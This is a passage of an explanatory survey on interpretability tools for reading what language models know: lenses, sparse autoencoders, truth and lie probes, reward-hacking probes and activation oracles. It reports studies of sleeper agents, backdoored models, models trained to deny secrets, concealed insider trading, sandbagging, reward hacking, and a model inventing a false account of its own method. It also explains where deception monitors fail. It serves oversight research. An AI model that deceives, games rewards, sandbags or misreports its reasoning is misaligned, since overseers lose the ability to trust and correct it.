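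Researchers have since improved SAEs. Smith and colleagues removed most features that were active on more than about 10% of tokens by adding a penalty that rises with the square of a feature's frequency. They also praised Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, for reducing absorption. But Barez and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey that better sparsity and reconstruction scores don't reliably make SAEs more useful in practice.

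### Reading activations as words

A different approach avoids the need to label features by using words the model already has. At the end of the network, an unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an activation from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of words, with no training required.

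The logit lens relies on a concept having the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end, but later layers may change that direction. Suppose a middle layer represents Mars as (1, 0), and the remaining layers rotate everything by a quarter turn. The concept then reaches the end as (0, 1), which W_U converts to "Mars". Applied to the middle layer, the logit lens would instead show whichever word corresponds to (1, 0).

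Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). If we slightly change one entry of an activation, the entries of the final activations change too, both at the same token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. Each number in it is the change in one final entry per unit of change in one earlier entry. For every layer l, the J-lens averages the tables:

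J_l = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l),

over tokens t, the same or later tokens t′, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The readout is then

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)).

In the Mars example, J_l would be the quarter turn, so the lens would rotate (1, 0) to (0, 1) and show "Mars". The logit lens is the special case in which J_l makes no change. Researchers need many passes through the model to calculate the tables, but they do this only once. Each reading then takes one extra matrix multiplication.

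An activation may make a word more likely in general or only because of what the prompt asks for, and any single prompt mixes these two effects. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel out the prompt-specific effects, leaving the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about an old painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of this appeared in the output. The researchers also asked the model to think of a sport, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby", which shows that the model was using the information the lens had found.

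One study compared several lenses on six sets of prompts for which the model should compute a known but unstated concept on the way to its answer. The J-lens recovered this concept most reliably on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. On one prompt about the colour of a planet, the logit lens gave meaningless fragments until more than halfway through the network. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. On the same prompt, it showed the answer, "red", from an early layer onwards and largely skipped the unstated concept, "Mars".

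### The limits of the Jacobian lens

The J-lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. On a transcript where a model was considering blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext", and a person had to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words of any length, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem. Even with whole words, the output is an unstructured list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without showing how the model connects them. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that most of the effect the lens measures falls on the next few tokens, so the lens may be a weak guide to plans the model would mention much later.

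More seriously, most of an activation lies outside the part that the J-lens describes. Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt activations from up to about 25 of the lens's word directions, which accounted for at most 10% of the variance. That small part is important for what a model can report. When the researchers swapped only this part of one concept for the same part of another, the new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. But a model can also use information outside this part. The model continued a past-tense passage in the correct tense even though the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

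This is a problem for recovering latent knowledge. If the predictor in the vault used information about the theft to generate the next camera image but was not disposed to output words about it, the J-lens might not show the theft. A suspicious word in the lens is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The J-lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a test in which the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers, even after the experimenter recalculated the J-lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30. A shortage of sequences probably doesn't explain the result, because ten were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an outside researcher commissioned by Anthropic accepts the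 main findings and expects the J-lens to be "useful (but limited)", mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour.

### The J++ lens

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, presented an improved version called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, and some positions contribute so much noise that they spoil the average. The new version sorts each layer's activations into clusters of similar ones, calculates a separate average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them:

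J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes how the developers choose the weights w. They use questions with a known intermediate step, such as how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and adjust the weights so that the lens shows "heart". In practice, the weights mostly remove clusters that give poor readings. The clusters are needed only at this stage, so the finished lens is still one matrix per layer and takes no longer to use.

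The J++ lens also borrows a change from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. When working backwards through the network, the R-lens treats some factors as constants, such as the divisor in each rescaling step, so that errors don't build up from layer to layer. For a question about the country where sushi originated, it showed "Japan" at layer 2, whereas the J-lens didn't until layer 14. On the misspelled word "aganst", it ranked "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never showed it. Some early layers that had looked empty through the J-lens therefore contained readable information. The R-lens did no better than the J-lens on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

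Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds unstated intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but their short update gives no figures. In an outside test, Petrowitsch and colleagues gave copies of the model Qwen3.5-4B hidden behaviours that a secret trigger would switch on, and compared the weights (the model's learned numbers) before and after. They used different lenses to translate the main changes into words and checked how highly each lens ranked a word for the hidden behaviour. The J++ lens ranked it higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings and higher than the J-lens did in 11. It also placed the word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The results were mixed when they translated differences in activations instead of weights, so the improvement may depend on what is being translated.

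### Several descriptions of the same activation

An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly without having found the model's own concepts. In the example, we made the activation (0.5, 0.87) by adding the diamond and the thief. Describing it with those two features gives a penalty of 2λ. But if the dictionary had room for another feature, "diamond and thief together", pointing in exactly this direction, that feature alone could reconstruct the activation at a penalty of λ. If the two concepts often occurred together, training would favour the combined feature over the separate ones we used.

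Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary much more. This is a problem for safety because signs of a hidden plan are likely to be rare.

Mathematicians have shown that if activations are sums of a few directions from a true dictionary, and those directions are close enough to perpendicular, training can recover a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. Barez and colleagues think the directions in language models probably overlap too much for this. They describe recent work that retrains the language model together with its SAE to keep the directions perpendicular, which makes the description unique. However, an auditor would then be studying the retrained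 model and would need to check that it still represents what the original did.

The J-lens has the same ambiguity. Its vocabulary has more words than an activation has dimensions, so many combinations of words add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues choose a combination by limiting the number of words, and they admit the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

Smith and colleagues doubt that a model has a single true set of concepts. Barez and colleagues recommend treating SAE features as "one valid approximate decomposition" and testing each important feature by intervention. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should affect much else. These tests can show that a feature is useful for describing what the model does, but not that it is the only useful one, since a combined feature and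 two separate ones might all pass.

We therefore shouldn't call any one list of features the model's knowledge, though the answer to a single question can be more reliable than the list. To check whether the thief is present in the activation (0.5, 0.87), we compare it with the thief's direction and get 0.5. We get the same result whether the dictionary has one combined feature or two separate ones, because both dictionaries rebuild the same activation. Real dictionaries leave out different parts of an activation, so their answers may differ slightly. A reader can avoid this by using the original activation, but it still has to find the right direction for the question.

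## The case for reading single answers with simple classifiers

To find out whether a model takes a statement to be true, or represents its own conduct as cheating, an overseer may only need to find one direction in activation space and measure how far each activation lies along it. This doesn't require a complete list of the model's concepts. There is reason to expect such directions to exist. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth is useful for many of the tasks that models learn. Training can therefore produce an internal representation of truth even in a model that outputs falsehoods.

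### How a probe learns a direction

A linear probe turns an activation h into a probability:

p = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The direction θ has as many entries as the activation h. To get θ · h, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. The number b moves the threshold, and σ converts the score to a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of zero giving 0.5.

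To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run them through the model and record the activations at one layer. The simplest method, difference in means, sets θ to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Logistic regression starts from arbitrary values of θ and b and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce −log p for true statements and −log(1 − p) for false ones. Neither method changes the language model. Suppose the activations have only two entries:

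| Statement | Activation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 1) | True |
| Paris is in Spain | (1, 3) | False |
| Cats are mammals | (5, 3) | True |
| Cats are reptiles | (3, 5) | False |

The averages are (4, 2) for the true statements and (2, 4) for the false ones, and the difference is (2, −2). Only the direction matters, so we can use θ = (1, −1). The point halfway between the averages then scores zero, so b = 0. Both true statements score 2, which gives a 0.88 probability of being true, and both false ones score −2, which gives 0.12. A new statement with the activation (6, 5) scores 1, which gives 0.73.

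The probe scores each token in a conversation, and researchers can combine the scores by averaging them, taking the highest, or learning weights that give some tokens more influence. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of these choices for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for investment advice. Averages and weighted averages did best, and one version performed about as well as specially trained language models while using up to a million times less compute.

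### Finding a direction without truth labels

People can label only what they know, so a probe trained on their labels might turn out to be a human simulator. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no truth labels in training and started much of the later work on the problem. It has five steps:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
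2. Record the model's activation for each text.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" texts are true. The loss for each question is [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
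5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The first term of the loss rewards consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the answer is "Yes" with a probability of 0.85. The loss needs both terms because a probe could get a perfect score on consistency alone by giving 0.5 to everything, or on confidence alone by giving 0 to everything.

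This calculation doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would flip so reliably between a statement and its negation. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because a fully confident probe with all its answers reversed also scores perfectly. For their evaluation, they chose whichever orientation gave the higher test accuracy, but they also described a way to choose it that in principle needs no labels.

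Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label. A probe trained with truth labels reached 83.7%. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with incorrectly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the extra text may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate errors. They did not test CCS on deliberate deception.

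### The most prominent feature may not be truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can be consistent without detecting knowledge. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let g be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = g and p⁻ = 1 − g has a consistency loss of [g − (1 − (1 − g))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because either g or 1 − g is zero. A probe that only detects whether the number of letters is even therefore scores as well as a perfect truth probe.

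A second theorem shows that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss formula, for any imperfect probe there is another with the same loss that gives whatever answers we choose. We construct it by replacing each probability p with 1 − p on the questions whose answers we want to change. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent all these alternatives, or that training would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments.

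The first experiment used film reviews, labelled by whether they were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The other two methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. CCS did so perfectly from many random starting points but not from others. Both texts in a pair ended with the same added word, so a probe that sorted reviews by that word had to detect the combination of the word and the label.

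A more realistic version described Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text being classified, but the examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted her answers on texts about companies but classified other topics well. The other two methods usually gave the right answer.

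Irrelevant wording also affected the probes. On questions that exploit common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, though a probe for the model's knowledge shouldn't need that instruction. CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation in the data without using logical consistency, so most of CCS's performance apparently came from the contrast pairs.

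Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect far more, because predicting internet text requires representing what many different groups believe. They think adding more rules of logic wouldn't help much, since a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's. A probe that found what the overseer believes would be another human simulator. However, the experiments don't prove that models represent Alice's beliefs, because the probe might only have checked whether her word matched the label.

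Another response is to remove the distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that ordinary normalisation removes the most prominent difference within a pair, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge. It proposes normalising groups of similar activations separately. With the "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, the added word would then no longer help the probe. But removing known distractions doesn't guarantee that what remains is the model's own view.

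The objection refutes the claim that consistency alone identifies knowledge. It doesn't rule out a truth direction, and probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments. Labels still help in newer work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

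### Probes for lies

To label a wrong answer as a lie rather than a mistake, researchers need evidence that the model can answer correctly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was prompted to deceive and wrongly answered a question that it otherwise answers correctly.

In an early test in 2024, Anthropic used probes on sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. It built the probes from activations in general exchanges where a model answered "yes" or "no" when asked if it was doing something dangerous. These exchanges contained no information about the trigger, yet the probes had an AUROC above 99%. They worked because these models represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently. Deception that arose in some other way might be represented less prominently.

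In 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on transcripts in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Apollo reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

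Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, then tested Apollo's method more widely, along with a new method of their own called Did-You-Lie. In Did-You-Lie, they ask the model "did you lie in the last message?" and apply a probe to the activation at its yes-or-no reply. When they told 31 models to lie about trivia, both methods generally worked better on more capable models.

The harder test used 13 model organisms with secrets they denied. One had learned to believe the user was female. It used feminine word forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only transcripts in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5.

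| Detector | Lies prompted on trivia | Model organisms trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. Apollo's was also close to chance when ordinary models were told to keep the same gender secret, so it probably doesn't work on this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on those models, which suggests that the model organisms' training made the lies harder to detect. The threshold was also part of Apollo's problem. The probe's AUROC on the model organisms was still 0.75, so lies tended to score higher than honest replies, but the cut-off set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them.

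A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the model organisms. The comparison favours this method because the researchers had selected transcripts whose reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may contribute to an audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

Assuming a single direction may be part of the difficulty. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a deception probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. One direction can be enough to detect a familiar kind of lie, and the best probes in this study were more than 90% accurate. But a different kind of lie might show up along a different direction. It is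 harder still to know whether probes trained on questions that people can check will work on questions they can't.

### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a bug in the program that grades the work. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), from Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, examined three leading open models: Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The models hacked in 50–96% of attempts on three benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers counted reasoning about hidden tests as hacking, along with copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem.

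Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference in means on simple, artificial examples of code. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only when someone runs a speed test, and another described an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembled the training examples, so the direction seems to represent gaming a measure in general rather than just a quirk of the code.

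Goodfire reports that its probes worked well beyond their training data and caught hacks that language models monitoring the written reasoning missed. At least half of the attempts were hacks, so a monitor that flagged every attempt would be right at least half the time. The value of a probe therefore depends on how rarely it flags honest work.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A company that processed a million neutral turns a day at the stricter threshold would get about 10,000 false alarms a day and miss about four in five of the transcripts with falsification.

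The *AgentDecept* result also shows why a successful probe doesn't establish that a model knows it is cheating. Gemini generated the transcripts, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them, so the probe detected what GLM represented about another model's text. A probe on the acting model could likewise respond to suspicious words the model had just written. Detecting those words is useful, but reading the output might work equally well.

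*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tries to separate the two. The researchers show a model a fixed solution to a programming task and ask about it, then record the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The score is

s = v · h / ‖v‖,

where v is a direction for one of three things: whether the solution is correct, what outcome the flawed test will give, or reasoning about how to exploit that test. Because the solutions stay the same throughout training, a change in the score can't come from the model writing different code. A model that increasingly distinguishes "this will pass" from "this is correct" would have the knowledge it needs to cheat, even before it does.

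Goodfire has also used probes on factual errors in long answers. Some probes pick out the factual claims, others classify them as true or false, and others detect whether the model corrected or withdrew the false ones. This gives researchers many small answers without requiring them to explain how the model produced the text.

### Does MechELK extract knowledge or supply it?

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, combine SAEs with interventions and report better results than either probes or CCS. (This is a different Park from the one who argued that detailed internals can't be understood in time.) They define latent knowledge as a linear function of the activations. Let h(x, y) be the activation for question x followed by answer y. A model has latent knowledge of the correct answer y* if it outputs something else, but some layer has a linear function φ with

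φ(h(x, y*)) > φ(h(x, y)) for every other answer y.

This definition is too easy to satisfy because the function can be different for every question. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Let c be its activation for the answer "Canberra" and s its activation for "Sydney", and choose φ(h) = (c − s) · h. Then φ(c) − φ(s) = ‖c − s‖², which is positive whenever the two activations differ. The model therefore has latent knowledge of Canberra by this definition, and an untrained network could meet it in the same way. Reversing the direction would equally show that a model that answers "Canberra" favours "Sydney" internally. Even with a few more answers, a suitable function will almost always exist, because the activations have thousands of dimensions. An ordinary probe avoids this problem by using the same direction for every question, including new ones.

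MechELK's method has three stages:

1. Locate: compare the SAE features for the correct answer with those for the wrong answers and select the ones that differ most. Choose the layer where copying in the activation from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of that answer.
2. Verify: push the activation along each selected feature's direction, and keep the features that make the correct answer more likely.
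3. Elicit: add a weighted sum of these directions to the activation and see what the model now answers.

The first two stages need the correct answer as an input. The 82.3% accuracy that Park and colleagues report for MechELK on one test with Llama-3-8B therefore largely measures how well the method can push a model towards an answer they already have. In the vault example, the overseer would have to tell the method whether the diamond was gone before asking. Their tests of removing each component don't include giving the method a wrong answer, which would show whether it can elicit falsehoods just as easily.

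The figures are also inconsistent. The stated average accuracies are 84.7% for MechELK, 78.5% for CCS and 75.6% for direct probing, but the main results average 83.4%, 74.0% and 68.4%. The stated figures for CCS and probing each match a single result rather than an average. CCS also beats the supervised probe by five or six points in every setting, whereas Burns and colleagues found the supervised probe more than 12 points ahead. Park and colleagues also mistakenly credit CCS to the paper that introduced the quirky models.

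The idea behind the second stage is still worthwhile, because an intervention tests whether the model uses the information. For a fair test, researchers would find one direction using questions with known answers, then apply that same direction to new questions without supplying the answers. If the direction gave the right answers and pushing along it also changed the model's output, that would be good evidence that the researchers had found knowledge the model uses.

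## The case for training language models to translate activations

A probe is trained to detect one thing, which somebody has to choose in advance and illustrate with examples. An auditor who wants to check for a hundred things needs a hundred probes, and one who doesn't know what to look for can't train any. Some researchers therefore want a language model that takes activations as input and produces answers in ordinary words. They agree that activations are too fine-grained for people to interpret by hand, but think a model could learn the translation from a large number of examples, much as networks have learned to describe photographs.

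If training a model to translate activations works, time becomes less of an obstacle. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) point out in *LatentQA* that studying circuits or individual neurons gets harder as models grow, whereas a trained translator improves with more data and a larger model. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) add in *Predictive Concept Decoders* that if an assistant succeeds at tasks such as predicting the effects of changes inside a model, it must have learned something true about the model's structure.

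But a translator, like any powerful decoder, could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answer from the reconstruction. Researchers call this text inversion, and it makes many of the results below harder to interpret.

### Putting an activation into a prompt

A language model starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. An activation from the same model has the same number of entries, so it can take the place of an embedding. Researchers write a prompt that contains a placeholder, such as a question mark, followed by an ordinary question. They then replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The model runs as usual and writes an answer, and its attention steps can use the activation as they would any other token.

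Two earlier methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, did this with an unmodified copy of the model. The results were unreliable because an activation from the middle of a network doesn't look like an embedding, and the copy had never met one in that position. Pan and colleagues kept the arrangement but trained the copy, which they call a decoder. With Llama-3-8B, they took activations from layer 15 and inserted them at the very start, which gives the decoder as many layers as possible to process them. Training adjusts the decoder to increase

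log p(answer | activations, question),

the log of the probability it gives to the correct answer.

### Where LatentQA gets its answers

Activations come without labels, so correct answers to questions about them are hard to get. Pan and colleagues obtain these answers by controlling what the model has to represent. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before a message such as "What color is the sky?" Anyone who has seen the instruction can answer "How will the assistant speak?" without examining the activations. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions, conversations, questions and answers. The final dataset covers 16,732 instructions, which give the model a goal, a persona or a piece of information.

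The decoder could simply read the word "pirate" from the activations at the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often gave it only the activations at the later message. Attention has already carried some information from the instruction into these later activations, so the decoder has to learn how that information is represented there.

The first test of the decoder covered six kinds of fact. For example, the decoder received activations from a phrase containing "LeBron James" and had to say which sport he plays. Its accuracy averaged 70%, compared with 38% for linear probes and 32% for a copy of Llama without the decoder's training. The comparison makes the decoder look better at reading activations than it is. Because the decoder is itself a copy of Llama, it only has to recognise James in the activations and can then recall the sport from its own training. A correct answer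 therefore doesn't show that the original model was representing the sport at that moment.

In a harder test, Pan and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a famous person and then gave it ordinary requests, such as writing a sentence with the word "antidote". As Claude Shannon, it wrote about a codebreaker, which would fit Alan Turing equally well. The decoder had only the activations from the user's message, but it named Shannon's information theory as the persona's most famous discovery. When all 25 possible personas were scientists, the decoder's answers led to the right one 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation. The lead was only 2.7 points with a more varied list, so the activations helped most when the text left several possibilities open.

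The decoder's error on new questions also fell when Pan and colleagues used larger models, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and when they used more of the training data.

### Activation oracles

LatentQA's training questions are mostly about hidden instructions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a reader that could handle questions very unlike those in its training. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. They trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds:

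- Questions about hidden instructions, taken from LatentQA.
- Yes-or-no questions about a text, such as "Is this statement true?", adapted from seven existing datasets.
- Text prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them.

Text prediction needs no labels, because any document supplies the right answer. Researchers can therefore make as much of this data as they like.

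The oracle also receives activations in a slightly different way. Karvonen and colleagues found that replacing the placeholder's numbers made activations grow too large during training. They instead add the activation to the placeholder's own list after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where h is the placeholder's list, v is the activation, and ‖ ‖ means length. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The formula shrinks v to (0, 5), so that its length matches, and the result is (3, 9). Activations from different layers vary greatly in length, and this scaling brings them all in at the same strength.

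The main tests used copies of the models that had learned secrets through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. The oracles had not been trained on activations from such copies. In one test, the model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. In another, the model followed secret instructions that arrived in an encoded form, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used internals. Across four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used internals, and on three of the tasks they matched or beat the best method of any kind.

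Another test ruled out text inversion by using prompts that didn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, gave them a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, the full oracle's accuracy was about 14%, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. The oracles clearly recovered some of the facts but missed most of them. We don't know how much there was to recover, because the open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts came as yes-or-no questions.

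More varied training data helped. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, the oracle trained on all three kinds of data did best. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with text prediction and one without. The oracle with text prediction did better on most measures, even though its training included far fewer questions with labelled answers. Increasing the total to a million examples improved results further.

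### Why the oracles were hard to use

Outside researchers soon tried activation oracles on problems closer to real safety work. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that the oracles had some success on tasks that resembled their training data but were of little practical use on the safety tasks tested.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to scoring. Oracles built from the Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), an oracle was only 50% accurate. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when sycophancy was present, with an AUROC of 0.83. As with Apollo's probe for lies, the oracle had detected a real signal, but its cut-off was in the wrong place.

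Bauer and colleagues also blame the LatentQA data. Many of its questions ask for details that the activations may not contain, so the oracle learns to guess or to give answers too vague to be wrong. They replaced these questions with ones about a model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a chain of reasoning, split it in two, and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that part.

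The new training questions raised the score on AObench, Bauer and colleagues' set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Three further changes raised it to 0.435: reading five neighbouring layers, using text the model had written itself for the prediction task, and inserting the activations more strongly. Bauer and colleagues say the oracles became marginally more capable and substantially easier to use, but still frequently make things up. Better questions produced the largest single gain, so the design of the training data may limit the oracles as much as its quantity.

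### Making the reader use a short list of concepts

An oracle gives no indication of what in the activations led to its answer. Huang and colleagues tried to make this visible by passing the information through a list short enough to inspect. Their Predictive Concept Decoder has two parts:

1. The encoder scores each activation a against a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, sets all but the 16 highest scores to zero, and turns the result back into a list the size of an activation: a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc).
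2. The decoder is a copy of the model with some extra trainable weights. It receives a′ in place of a token's embedding, along with a question, and writes an answer.

The encoder selects concepts without access to the question, so they have to be useful for many questions. The decoder has no access to the original activation, so all its information about the model comes from those 16 concepts. A separate procedure labels the concepts much as researchers label SAE features.

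An SAE learns to rebuild the activation, whereas this encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict what comes next. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B reads the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the middle piece, and the decoder tries to predict the last. The loss is

−Σ log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, encoded activations),

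where sₜ is token t of the last piece. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married. The labels come from the model's behaviour. Researchers ask it several questions after a conversation and keep the conversation only if the replies consistently point to the same assumption.

The results on scaling are mixed. In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use until Huang and colleagues added a loss term that revives them. With this term, the concepts became easier to label and covered more user attributes as training data increased, but the gains started to level off after about 100 million tokens. With more data, ordinary SAEs with 50 active features overtook the encoder. SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions also levelled off, so the gains may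 have slowed because the objective is too easy to teach the encoder much more. A plateau at 100 million tokens, a tiny amount by the standards of language models, is a serious problem for a method whose main attraction is that it should improve with scale.

The decoder's performance on practical tasks kept improving up to 72 million training tokens, the amount Huang and colleagues used for their main version. They tested whether the decoder could tell that a jailbreak was about to make the model give dangerous instructions. When the request was hidden in a story about a dream, the decoder mentioned the dangerous action in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in fewer than 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak based on a word game, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate, so the limit was excluding important information.

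In another test, the researchers asked the model for a large prime number and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. When asked how it found the number, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. Predictive Concept Decoders and LatentQA were both much better than the model's own explanations at revealing the shortcut. But both methods used activations from the prompt that contained the shortcut, so they may have succeeded by text inversion. That would still expose the model's false explanation, but reading the prompt would expose it too.

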